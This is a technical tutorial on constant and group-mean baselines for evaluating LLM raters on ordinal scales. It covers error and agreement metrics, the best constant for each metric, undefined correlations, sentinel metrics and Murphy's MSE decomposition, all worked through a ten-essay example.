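# Constant baselines in ordinal scoring: why predicting the mean can match or beat a large language model, and how to use such baselines in evaluation

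## What is a constant baseline, and what does it test?

A constant baseline predicts the same score for every item. Researchers use it as a minimum standard when they test how well another method predicts human scores. A large language model (LLM) sometimes fails to beat this baseline, even though it reads each essay before grading it.

Suppose a teacher grades ten essays from 1 to 5, and an LLM grades the same ten:

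| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| LLM | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| LLM's error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Error of "always 4" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The LLM's scores differ from the teacher's grades by 1.0 levels on average. Giving every essay a 4, without reading any, would reduce the average error to 0.6. Still, the LLM's scores don't look like pure noise. The teacher's grades differ in 32 of the 45 possible pairs of essays. The LLM puts 17 of those pairs in the teacher's order, reverses 7, and ties the other 8.

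Four is the median of these ten grades, so in a real evaluation the constant would have to come from other essays that the teacher had already graded. The essays are also invented, and ten are far too few to show that this ordering isn't luck, but the arithmetic is the same for ten thousand essays.

### Scores on an ordered scale

Ordinal scoring assigns each item one level on an ordered scale, so some mistakes are worse than others. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clock Drawing Test, in which a patient draws a clock showing 11:10 and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Scoring a 5 as a 4 matters little, but scoring it as a 1 could send a healthy person for a dementia work-up.

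Ordered levels aren't necessarily evenly spaced, though. The gap between a 2 and a 3 may be wider than the gap between a 4 and a 5, and anyone who averages errors in levels assumes the gaps are equal. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tell the model in one of their prompts to consider the distance between grades equal, but the human graders may not have considered it equal.

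An LLM rater is a large language model prompted to score an item, usually with a written rubric and often with no training on the task. Essays are the classic application. Kucia and colleagues' largest data set has 24,728 essays by American pupils, scored from 1 to 6. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), four LLMs and a panel of experts rate simulated counselling dialogues from 1 to 5 in half points. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Thelwall, Pride and colleagues used six open-weight models to score 2,267 applications to two British research councils.

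LLMs also grade the output of other LLMs, which saves a lot of expensive human reading. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) audited 33 configurations of such judges on AI-written answers to workplace tasks. People with experience in the occupation had rated these answers on a nine-point scale, where 7 means just good enough to use without edits.

Before relying on an LLM rater, researchers compare its scores with labels, which are human scores for the same items. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the common approach as treating the LLM as a virtual annotator and measuring how far it agrees with human annotators. Lyu and Thompson use one worker's rating per answer as the label, while Thelwall and his colleagues average several reviewers' scores. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) also compares each human rater with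 the rest of the group, so that the LLM's agreement with humans can be judged against how well humans agree with each other.

### The measures

In the formulas below, y is an item's label, x is the rater's score for it, n is the number of items, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y. Each entry ends with the LLM's result on the ten essays.

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance from the label, in levels: (1/n) Σ |x − y|. Result: 1.0.
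- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is √[(1/n) Σ (x − y)²]. Squaring makes one miss of two levels cost as much as four misses of one level. Result: 1.18.
- Exact match is the share of items with x = y. Result: 0.2.
- Within-one accuracy is the share of items with |x − y| ≤ 1. Result: 0.8.
- Pearson's r measures how closely scores and labels follow a straight line: Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)²]. Adding 2 to every score, or doubling them all, leaves it unchanged. Result: 0.34.
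- Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores, with tied items sharing their average rank. Result: 0.34.
- Kendall's tau compares pairs of items. With C pairs in the same order as the labels and D in the reverse order, the version for data with ties is (C − D) / √(A · B), where A and B count the pairs that the rater and the labels, respectively, do not tie. Result: (17 − 7) / √(36 · 32) = 0.29.
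- Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 − O/E. O is the mean squared difference between scores and labels, and E is the mean squared difference to expect from dealing the same scores out to the items at random. Result: 1 − 1.4/2.04 = 0.31.
- R squared is 1 − Σ (x − y)² / Σ (y − ȳ)². Result: 1 − 14/6.4 = −1.19.
- The skill score is 1 − (rater's error / baseline's error). It is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for one no better than the baseline, and negative for a worse one. Result, with MAE and "always 4": 1 − 1.0/0.6 = −0.67.

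Some authors use the name R squared for the square of Pearson's r, which can't be negative and is 0.12 for the ten essays. That version measures how well the scores would predict the labels after being adjusted by a fitted straight line, whereas the version in the list measures how well the unadjusted scores predict them.

The ten measures are worth reporting together because they can lead to different conclusions about the same scores. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports MAE beside its correlations because a judge that is too strict by the same amount every time can have a high r and still give scores far from the human ones. Within-one accuracy can also hide differences. On 597 clock drawings, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 was within one level 92% of the time and a vision model trained on such drawings 91% of the time, but the trained model's MAE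 was 0.52 and GPT-5's was 0.67.

Rank measures can also be applied to the systems being evaluated instead of the items. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) uses MAE to measure how close the LLM's relevance labels are to people's own ratings, and Kendall's tau to check whether the two sets of labels put competing recommender systems in the same order. An LLM's labels could be far from people's ratings and still put the systems in nearly the same order.

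QWK and R squared both compare the LLM's mean squared error, 1.4, with a baseline error. QWK divides it by 2.04, the error of the LLM's own scores after a random shuffle, and R squared divides it by 0.64, the error of always answering with the average label. The LLM's error is therefore smaller than that of its shuffled scores but more than twice that of the average. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of 890 QWK results on children's short answers, treats QWK as effectively a measure of accuracy. That is reasonable when agreement is high, but it can mislead at a QWK of 0.31, because a positive QWK doesn't guarantee that the errors are smaller than a constant's.

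### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians use a constant baseline whenever they calculate R squared. The denominator of R squared is the squared error from always predicting the mean, so an R squared of zero means the model's squared error equals that baseline's.

In weather forecasting, the standard reference is either climatology, the long-term average for the place and season, or persistence, which repeats the latest observation. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, defines accuracy as closeness to what happened and skill as the gain in accuracy over the unskilled reference. A forecaster may be accurate without being skilful, simply because the weather is easy to forecast. The site's general skill score is (score − reference) / (perfect − reference), which reduces to the formula in the list when the score measures error and a perfect forecast scores 0.

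The same site lists Cohen's kappa, the unweighted version of QWK, as a skill score whose reference is random chance. It adds that chance is usually not the best forecast to compare with, and that climatology or persistence may be better. Reporting kappas for more graders would not solve this problem, because they would all be measured against the same weak reference.

Machine learning libraries include constant baselines as ready-made models. Weka's ZeroR classifier, also called 0-R, predicts the mean for a numeric target and the mode for a nominal one, according to Weka's *Class ZeroR* page. In Python, scikit-learn has included *DummyRegressor* since version 0.13. An early documentation page, scikit-learn's *sklearn.dummy.DummyRegressor*, lists only the mean of the training targets as a prediction. The current class can also predict their median, another quantile or any number the user supplies,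 and the right choice depends on the measure of error. Both pages include the advice "Do not use it for real problems."

A constant baseline can still be hard to beat. In a 2024 competition, teams predicted the difficulty of 201 medical exam questions after training on 466 others. The organisers' baseline was a DummyRegressor with an RMSE of 0.311. Felice and Duran Karaoz (2024), in *The British Council submission to the BEA 2024 shared task*, report that only 35% of the submitted systems beat it, and that the winner reached 0.299. They also tried Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients, with five different selections of text features, and got an RMSE of 0.315 every time. ZeroR, which always predicts the training mean, scored 0.3150 on the same data. Presumably the penalty had shrunk every coefficient to zero, so Lasso was also predicting the mean.

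*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether LLMs can predict how language-model training runs will turn out, and reports a skill score beside each MAE. Readers can compare the skill scores across data sources, but not the MAEs, which are in each source's own loss units. The paper's trained predictor has a skill score of 0.675 on pretraining and fine-tuning runs and −0.311 on reinforcement-learning runs.

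### What the comparison tests

The constant uses no information about the item, so its accuracy depends only on where the labels usually fall. Comparing a rater's error with the constant's error therefore tests whether the rater's unadjusted scores contain enough information about individual items to predict their labels more closely than the typical label does.

Scores unrelated to the items cannot beat the best constant in the long run, so a rater that clearly beats it on enough items must be picking up something about them. Losing is harder to interpret, because a rater can pick up something about the items and still lose. The LLM in the example seems to do this. It loses because it spreads its scores far more widely than such a weak correlation can support.

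The comparison does not test whether a judge is useful for ranking. In an example from Lyu and Thompson, a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge puts the summaries in the same order as the worker, but its MAE is 4, while always predicting 7 would give an MAE of 1.2.

The reverse happens in their real data. One control gives every answer the average rating from the training set. Its average score is 0.05 points below the workers' average, closer than that of any of the 33 LLM configurations, but it cannot rank any answer above another.

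Thelwall and colleagues conclude that rank correlation is the only useful measure for grant applications. In one funding call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma 3 27B's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Measures of error would penalize the model for that difference in scale, even though funding panels use scores to rank proposals. The conclusion seems right for a funder deciding which applications to read first, and a constant baseline can't help with that decision because it gives every application the same score.

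The argument doesn't apply to uses that depend on the level of the score. All 33 judge configurations in Lyu and Thompson's audit ordered answers better than chance, but the share of answers they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. A school that enters an LLM's number in a pupil's record is also using the level. For the ten essays above, its recorded grades would be further from the teacher's, on average, than if it had given everyone a 4. Still, nobody would want the school to give everyone a 4. *Forecast verification* gives the similar example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is high in quality but has little value.

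## Which constant is the right baseline for each metric?

The constant in the ten-essay example was "always 4" because the example measured mean absolute error. For squared error, the best constant would have been 3.6. Each measure of error has its own best constant, and a rater that beats some other constant may still do worse than the best one.

The table compares the LLM with three constants on those ten essays. The teacher's grades have a mean of 3.6 and a median and mode of 4.

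| Prediction | RMSE | MAE | Exact match | Within-one | QWK | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 30% | 90% | 0 | undefined |
| Always 3.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0% | 80% | 0 | undefined |
| Always 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 50% | 90% | 0 | undefined |
| LLM | 1.18 | 1.00 | 20% | 80% | 0.31 | 0.34 |

This LLM has a higher RMSE and MAE than all three constants, so it does worse than the baseline whichever one we choose. But a better LLM with an MAE of 0.65 would beat the mean and lose to the median, and its developers could truthfully report that it beats a constant baseline.

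### The best constant for each measure of error

For squared error, the best constant is the mean. Take any constant c and write each error as (c − ȳ) + (ȳ − y). Squaring and averaging gives

(1/n) Σ (c − y)² = (1/n) Σ (y − ȳ)² + (c − ȳ)²

because the deviations from the mean add up to zero and the cross term disappears. The first term on the right is the variance of the labels, which doesn't depend on c. The second is smallest when c equals ȳ. The essays' variance is 0.64, so "always 4" has a mean squared error of 0.64 + 0.4² = 0.80.

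For absolute error, the best constant is the median. Raising the constant slightly from 3.6 moves it away from the four essays graded 3 or lower and towards the six graded 4 or higher, so the total error falls. It keeps falling until the constant reaches 4. Above 4, the constant moves away from nine grades and towards only one, so the error rises. The same argument works for any set of labels, so the error is lowest where no more than half of them lie on either side. If half the labels are 3s and half are 4s, every number from 3 to 4 is a median, and all of them do equally well.

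For exact match, the best constant is the mode, the most common level, because a constant matches only the labels equal to it. According to *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021), zero-one loss, which counts every miss as 1 and every hit as 0, is essentially the only loss for count data that always makes the mode the single best prediction. The mode is therefore a poor default for MAE or RMSE.

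For within-one accuracy, a constant is correct for every label at most one level away. That covers three levels if the constant is a level, but only two if it falls between levels. The best constant is therefore the centre of the three-level window that contains the most labels. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, describe the general case, in which a prediction is wrong if it misses by more than some tolerance ε, and the best prediction is the midpoint of the interval of width 2ε that contains the most probability. For the ten essays, the windows 2 to 4 and 3 to 5 each contain nine grades, so "always 3" and "always 4" tie at 90%. The mean, 3.6, is within one level of only the 3s and the 4s.

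These constants can be far apart when labels form two clusters. For example, 100 essays might include 30 with a grade of 1, 5 with a 2, 20 with a 3, 25 with a 4 and 20 with a 5. The mean and the median are both 3, the mode is 1, and the three-grade window containing the most essays is centred on 4. Always predicting 3 lands within one level of the grade for 50% of the essays, and always predicting 4 does so for 65%. An LLM that lands within one level for 55% would beat "always 3" but lose to "always 4".

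The metric also matters for raters that use information about each item. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. One forecaster, the statistician, knows how the values arise and always predicts the true mean for the day. Another, the pessimist, predicts 0.05 every day. The statistician has the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97. The values are so skewed that each day's median is less than half its mean. The statistician loses on MAE only because she reports the mean, and a forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the median gets an MAE of 0.86.

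Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters in advance which measure will apply, or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median, and using a measure that suits it. Asking an LLM for "a score from 1 to 5" does neither. The effect of a mismatch is probably smaller on a five-level scale, which leaves less room for extreme values, but a rater that reports averages could still have a somewhat higher MAE when most labels are at the top of the scale.

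### Kappa and correlation

Every constant gets a QWK of 0, so it doesn't matter which one is used as the baseline. QWK is 1 − O/E, where O is the mean squared error of the predictions and E is the average of that error over random shuffles of the predictions. Shuffling ten identical predictions changes nothing, so O equals E. Both are 0.80 for "always 4" and 7.4 for "always 1".

The formula can also be written in terms of covariance:

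QWK = 2 · cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

A constant has zero covariance with the labels, so the numerator is zero. QWK is therefore zero too, unless every label equals the constant. In that case, O and E are both zero, and QWK is undefined even though every prediction is correct. For the LLM, the formula gives 2 · 0.32 / (1.36 + 0.64 + 0.04) = 0.31.

The correlations are undefined for any constant. Pearson's r becomes zero divided by zero, because the scores have no spread. Spearman's rho has the same problem because the ranks are constant too, and Kendall's tau has a denominator of zero because a constant ties every pair. It would therefore be wrong to report that a constant has a correlation of 0 with the labels, although the intention is usually clear.

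Software generally returns NaN (not a number) when a metric is undefined. SciPy does this for Pearson's r when the input is constant, and issues a warning. It also warns when the input is nearly constant, because rounding errors can then make r inaccurate. For kappa, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.cohen kappa score* page describes a similar warning and NaN for undefined cases, and since version 1.9 users can choose a replacement value. NeuroSpin's *nidl.metrics.regression.pearson r* has an option, off by default, that replaces an undefined correlation with 1 if the predictions are perfect and with 0 otherwise.

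### How undefined correlations distort averages

A single NaN is easy to notice, but it is easier to miss when researchers average correlations across groups of items, because many programs silently skip missing values.

Suppose an LLM grades pupils' answers to ten essay questions. Its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the teacher's on four questions. On the other six, it gives every essay the same score, so the correlation is undefined. The LLM's average correlation is 0.5 if we skip the undefined values and 0.2 if we count them as zeros. A second LLM with a correlation of 0.4 on all ten questions would rank below the first if we skip them and above it if we count them as zeros.

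This has happened in machine translation, where researchers test automatic scorers of translations, called metrics, against human judgements. For each source segment, usually a sentence, they correlate the two sets of scores across the systems that translated it, then average over segments. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, examined the 2022 metrics competition at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. On English-to-German translations, a scorer called MaTESe averaged a Kendall's tau of 0.281, ahead of Metric-X at 0.270. But MaTESe gives many tied scores, so its average covered only 773 segments, against 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 segments, Metric-X averaged 0.296, ahead of MaTESe.

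Developers could exploit the rule to raise a metric's reported correlation. Deutsch and colleagues sorted Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width buckets, which made many similar scores identical. The hardest segments, where the translations were close in quality, then tended to drop out of the average, and the correlation rose by a large margin. LLM raters that answer in whole levels create ties in a similar way, especially when each group has only a few items.

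Replacing undefined correlations with zeros solves that problem but can penalise even a rater that matches the human scores exactly. If the human scores in a group are all equal, the correlation is undefined for every rater, so every rater gets a zero. Deutsch and colleagues object to zeros for this reason. At a minimum, a comparison of averages should use only the groups where every rater has a defined correlation, and state how many groups this excludes.

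Their own solution replaces the correlation with a form of pairwise accuracy, which is the share of all pairs that the scorer either puts in the human order or correctly ties. This measure is always defined. A constant ties every pair, so it gets the share of pairs that the humans tied. The teacher tied 13 of the 45 essay pairs, so any constant gets 0.29. The LLM orders 17 pairs correctly and shares one tie with the teacher, so it gets 18/45, or 0.40. On the English-to-German data, where humans tied more than half the pairs, a constant gets 0.534 and the best scorer, Metric-X, gets only 0.605. Someone who saw 0.605 without the constant's result could easily take chance to be 0.5 and overestimate the scorer's achievement.

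### Training constants and oracle constants

A training constant is computed from labels on other items, such as essays the teacher graded last year, while an oracle constant is computed from the test labels. All the constants in the table above are oracle constants, and so is the mean in the usual formula for R squared. The study of LLMs and experts rating counselling dialogues also reports an oracle constant.

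No real predictor could know an oracle constant, which is computed from the test labels, but its advantage over a constant computed from training labels is often small. If the training and test labels come from the same population with variance σ², the expected squared error is σ²(1 + 1/m) when the mean of m training labels is used to predict new items, and σ²(1 − 1/n) when the mean of n test labels is used to predict those same n labels. With a standard deviation of 0.8 and 100 labels in each set, the RMSE is about 0.804 for the training mean and 0.796 for the oracle.

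A change in the labels increases the error much more. If last year's essays had an average grade of 3.0, the training mean would have a mean squared error of 0.64 + 0.6² = 1.00 on this year's ten essays, raising its RMSE from 0.80 to 1.00. A rater with an RMSE of 0.9 would beat this training constant but lose to the oracle. Both results would be correct, because the first compares the rater with a constant that someone could have chosen in advance, and the second with the best constant for these essays.

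The mode and the centre of the fullest window are less stable than the mean, because a few labels can move them by a whole level or more. Dearborn and Frongillo discuss a simulation with two peaks of slightly different height. At each of several interval widths, the estimated centre was nearer to the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials. Their example uses continuous data, and five levels are easier to count. If two levels are almost equally common, choosing the wrong one also lowers accuracy only slightly on average. Still, the oracle always picks whichever level did better in the test set, so its advantage is largest in small samples.

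With no separate training set, researchers can predict each essay's grade from the mean of the other nine grades. The RMSE for the ten essays is then 0.89, a reasonable estimate of the error from using a training-set mean. But these predictions aren't constant. Leaving out a 5 lowers the mean of the remaining grades to 3.44, and leaving out a 2 raises it to 3.78. Higher grades therefore get lower predictions, and the correlation between grades and predictions is exactly −1. This correlation is an artefact of the method, so only the error measures are worth reporting for this baseline.

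Squared error also slightly favours the constant when the LLM must answer in whole levels but the mean can be a fraction such as 3.6. If the best prediction for an essay, given its text, is 3.4, an LLM that has to answer 3 adds 0.4² = 0.16 to its expected squared error. If the fractions are evenly spread, rounding adds 1/12 on average, or about 0.08, which matters when the constant's squared error is only 0.64. The easiest remedy is to report the rounded mean as well, or to let the LLM answer in decimals. MAE doesn't have this problem when the labels are whole levels, because at least one median is then a whole level too. Exact match favours the LLM, since a mean of 3.6 can never equal a whole-number grade.

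### Group-mean baselines

A group-mean baseline gives every item the average label of its group. The group could be an essay prompt, a rater, a user or a subject area. Like a constant, this baseline ignores differences between items in the same group, but its correlation with the labels across all groups can be very high.

Take two prompts with equally many essays. The grades average 2 on one prompt and 4 on the other, and the standard deviation within each prompt is 0.5. Predicting 2 for every essay on the first prompt and 4 for every essay on the second uses no information about any single essay. The variance between the prompts is 1 and the variance within them is 0.25, so the correlation is

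r = √[between / (between + within)] = √(1 / 1.25) = 0.89

QWK is no longer zero either. The covariance formula gives 2 · 1 / (1 + 1.25), or 0.89 again. The RMSE is 0.5, compared with 1.12 for predicting the overall mean of 3. Within each prompt, however, the predictions are constant, so the correlation is undefined.

An LLM could reach a pooled correlation (one computed over all the essays at once) of 0.8 here just by recognising the prompts. Conversely, an LLM that orders the essays well within each prompt can have a low pooled correlation because it is too strict on one prompt and too lenient on the other. It therefore helps to report the pooled correlation, the average correlation within groups, and the group-mean baseline's results together.

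In recommender systems, the natural group is the user. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2025) tested eight LLMs on predicting a user's rating of a film, recipe or book. One baseline was the mean of the user's five past ratings. The LLMs saw the same five ratings, along with descriptions of the items and, in one version of the prompt, the user's written reviews. The table shows the best LLM result on each measure when the prompt included those reviews.

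| Data set | RMSE, user average | RMSE, best LLM | Spearman's rho, user average | Spearman's rho, best LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2.241 | 2.037 (GPT-4.1) | 0.231 | 0.488 (o3) |
| Recipes | 0.651 | 0.709 (Qwen3 8B) | 0.270 | 0.244 (o3) |
| Books | 1.126 | 1.175 (Qwen3 8B) | 0.353 | 0.331 (o3) |

Of the eight LLMs, only GPT-4.1 and o3 had lower errors than the user average on films. On recipes and books, no LLM had a lower RMSE than the user average, with or without reviews in the prompt. Asking the LLMs to write an imaginary review before giving a score didn't change that, although it raised o3's rho on books to 0.368, just above the baseline's. Matrix factorisation, a standard method that learns a set of numbers for each user and item, did far worse on recipes, with an RMSE of 1.512.

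The user average uses nothing about the film, recipe or book, but it has a positive rank correlation because some users are more generous than others. This matters when interpreting the LLMs' correlations, since an LLM could also get a rho of about 0.27 on recipes by repeating each user's usual rating.

Ryu and Yanaka suggest that the LLMs did badly on recipes and books because most ratings there are close to the maximum, which favours always predicting a high score. A single constant for all users would have tested this directly, but their only baselines were the user average and matrix factorisation. The users' consistency probably helped these baselines as well. The standard deviation of a user's ratings averaged 0.44 for recipes and 0.74 for books, so past ratings were a good guide to the next one.

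### Sentinel metrics

A group-mean baseline needs labels from each group. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduces trained baselines, called sentinel metrics, that can estimate a group's mean without those labels. They are deliberately given incomplete information to expose flaws in how WMT compared scorers. One sentinel predicts a translation's quality from the source sentence alone, and another from only the reference, a human translation of the same sentence. Both give every system's translation of a sentence the same score, regardless of quality.

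A fair test should rank sentinel scorers last. On WMT 2023's Chinese-to-English data, the source-only sentinel, which doesn't see the translation, had a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.540 with human scores. That was higher than GEMBA-MQM, a scorer that uses GPT-4, at 0.449, and the widely used COMET, at 0.396. When Perrella and colleagues calculated correlations among translations of the same sentence, they recorded the sentinel's correlation as 0, which put it last. GEMBA-MQM moved from the seventh group of statistically similar scorers to the first.

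The explanation is that some sentences are harder to translate than others. A model can learn from past human scores that long sentences, for example, tend to get worse translations, and predicting this raises its pooled correlation. Perrella and colleagues suspect that leading scorers also learn such patterns. XCOMET-Ensemble, the top scorer on that data, had a correlation of 0.750 with the source-only sentinel and only 0.650 with the human scores. It also almost never gave more than 0.9 to translations longer than 400 characters, though human annotators had rated many of them perfect or nearly perfect. These results are only suggestive because, as Perrella and colleagues acknowledge, XCOMET and the sentinel have similar designs and learned from largely the same data.

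The WMT 2021 organisers preferred pooling because they thought grouping gave only a partial view. Pooling is also the only one of WMT's options that tests whether scores mean the same thing across different sentences and systems. A school that compares grades across essay prompts needs the same test. But the sentinels' results show how much of a pooled correlation can come from the groups alone, so pooling is much safer when a group-mean baseline is reported with it.

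Perrella and colleagues also found a problem with tuning on test labels. To use pairwise accuracy with scorers that rarely give exact ties, Deutsch and colleagues had counted differences below a threshold as ties, using whichever threshold worked best for each scorer on the test set. This in effect gives every scorer an oracle setting. Perrella and colleagues added tiny random noise to GEMBA-MQM's scores, which broke its ties at random but otherwise kept its order. When they removed all the pairs that humans had tied, the noisy copy ranked second and the original second to last, because the noise had made the scores easier to tune. Choosing the threshold on separate data didn't fully solve the problem, because the rankings then depended on whether both sets had a similar share of ties.

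In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) compare scores within groups without averaging many small correlations. They take the difference between every two translations of the same sentence and calculate a single Pearson correlation over the differences from all sentences. When the groups are equal in size, this equals subtracting each group's mean from its scores and labels and correlating what remains. A group where the scorer gives identical scores stays in the calculation. The result is undefined only if the scores are identical within every group or the labels are. Dilanni and Deutsch set the result to 0 when the scorer's differences are all the same.

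On the 2024 English-to-German data, the source-only and reference-only sentinels ranked 13th and 15th of 26 scorers by pooled correlation, but tied for last by the new measure. The method is sensitive to extreme outliers, which matters less on a five-level scale than for translation scores that can range from −100 to 0.

*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) later used a newer version of the source-only sentinel to select sentences for harder test sets. Translations of the selected sentences got substantially lower human scores than translations of randomly chosen ones. The model had evidently learned something about which sentences are difficult, as expected from Perrella and colleagues' explanation of the sentinel's high pooled correlation.

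## Why does a weakly correlated rater lose to the mean?

A rater loses to the mean when its scores vary too much for how weakly they correlate with the labels. Scoring an item above or below the mean reduces the error only if the item's label is on the same side of the mean and far enough from it.

In the ten-essay example, the LLM gave a 5 to four essays that the teacher graded 3, 4, 4 and 5. Those grades average 4.0, against 3.6 for all ten essays, so the LLM was right to put this group above the rest. But it scored them 1.2 levels above its own average, while the teacher's grades for them averaged only 0.4 levels above the teacher's overall average. The LLM also scored two essays 1.8 levels below its average, while the teacher's grades for those two averaged only 0.1 below the teacher's overall average.

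### The error formula

Three numbers determine how a rater's squared error compares with the mean's:

- r is the Pearson correlation between scores and labels.
- k is the spread ratio, the standard deviation of the scores divided by that of the labels.
- b is the average bias, x̄ − ȳ, divided by the standard deviation of the labels.

To see why, write each error as

x − y = (x̄ − ȳ) + (x − x̄) − (y − ȳ)

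Then square it and average over the items. The cross terms that involve x̄ − ȳ disappear, because deviations from an average add up to zero. This leaves

MSE = var(x) + var(y) − 2 · cov(x, y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²

where MSE is the mean squared error. The covariance equals r times the two standard deviations, so dividing everything by the variance of the labels gives

MSE / var(y) = 1 + k² − 2rk + b²

Always predicting the mean of the labels gives an MSE of var(y), so the left side is the rater's MSE divided by the baseline's. The rater beats the baseline if this ratio is below 1. The formula is exact for any distribution of scores and labels.

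For the ten essays, the standard deviations are 1.17 for the LLM and 0.80 for the teacher, so k is 1.46. The LLM's average is 0.2 levels too high, so b is 0.25, and r is 0.34. The formula gives

1 + 2.13 − 1.00 + 0.06 = 2.19

which matches the errors calculated directly, 1.4 for the LLM and 0.64 for the mean.

The 1 is the error from predicting the mean. The k² term is the error added by the spread of the rater's scores, whether or not they track the labels. The 2rk term is subtracted because the scores tend to rise and fall with the labels. For the LLM, the spread adds 2.13 and the correlation subtracts only 1.00.

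### When a rater beats the mean

The rater beats the mean only if k² + b² is less than 2rk. Without bias, this simplifies to k being less than 2r.

The error that spread adds grows with the square of the spread ratio k, but the error it removes grows only in proportion to k. An unbiased rater with any positive correlation can therefore beat the mean by keeping its scores close enough to the average. Its advantage is largest at k = r and disappears at k = 2r. With an r of 0.34, the LLM would need a spread ratio below 0.69 to beat the mean, which is less than half its actual ratio.

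An unbiased rater whose scores are as spread out as the labels (k = 1) needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat the mean. The World Meteorological Organization reports the same result for weather forecasts in its *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*. Forecasts with no overall bias and the same amplitude as the observations don't beat climatology unless their correlation exceeds approximately 0.5. The threshold is approximate because the system leaves the year being forecast out of the climatology, which makes it slightly less accurate than the mean of all the years.

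LLM raters' correlations with human ratings are often below 0.5. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares an LLM judge with the average of three human raters on participants' submissions for three tasks. Spearman's rho was 0.575 for image generation, 0.171 for outreach and 0.156 for building acronyms. If Pearson's r was similar, the judge could have beaten the mean on acronyms only if the spread of its ratings was less than about 0.31 times that of the human ratings. On image generation, it could have beaten the mean with a spread up to 1.15 times the human spread.

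A strong correlation doesn't guarantee a suitable spread either. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a human and an LLM judge rated 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contained the raw output of a decompiler, a program that turns compiled software back into source code, and a version refined by an LLM. The two sets of ratings had a rho of 0.77, but the judge's average gap between raw and refined code was 2.8 times the human's. The ratio of these gaps isn't a spread ratio, but if all the judge's scores were stretched that much, the judge would lose to the mean even with a correlation of 0.77, because k would have to be below 1.54. With only one human rater, it is also unclear whether the human or the judge misjudged the size of the gap.

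Bias makes the condition stricter. The rater now beats the mean only if k² − 2rk + b² < 0, which requires a spread ratio k between r − √(r² − b²) and r + √(r² − b²). If the size of b is at least r, the rater cannot beat the mean at any spread. With its current bias, the essay LLM could beat the mean only with a spread ratio between 0.11 and 0.58.

Bias can make even a perfectly correlated rater lose to the mean. The judge in Lyu and Thompson's example rated every case summary 4 levels too low. Its r and k are both 1, but its MSE, which is all due to bias, is eight times the mean's.

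The condition is also useful when a paper reports only averages and standard deviations. For Gemma 3 27B's scores in Thelwall and colleagues' funding call, k is 0.35 and b is 0.40, so Gemma would need a correlation above 0.41 to have a lower squared error than predicting the reviewers' mean, or above 0.18 if it had no bias.

### Murphy's decomposition

Meteorologists have used a version of this formula for decades. The skill score for squared error is one minus the ratio above, or 2rk − k² − b². Completing the square gives

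skill = r² − (r − k)² − b²

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1988. *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) applies it to models of river flow. Hydrologists call the same skill score the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE.

The r² term is the squared correlation. Murphy called (r − k)² the conditional bias, which means that the size of the rater's error depends on the score it gives. He called b² the unconditional bias, which is the rater's tendency to be too generous or too strict on average.

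The line that best predicts labels from scores has slope r/k, and conditional bias disappears when this slope is 1. For the ten essays the slope is 0.24, so when the LLM scores one essay a level higher than another, the teacher's grade is on average only about a quarter of a level higher.

The LLM's skill is

0.118 − 1.243 − 0.063 = −1.188

Conditional bias accounts for nearly all of the lost skill. Subtracting 0.2 from every score would remove the unconditional bias but lower the MSE only from 1.40 to 1.36. A rater with the same skill score and a large b² would need a very different correction, so the three terms are more informative than the total. The WMO's system requires forecasting centres to report all three for each point on a map. Climpred, a Python package for evaluating climate forecasts, has separate functions for the two biases.

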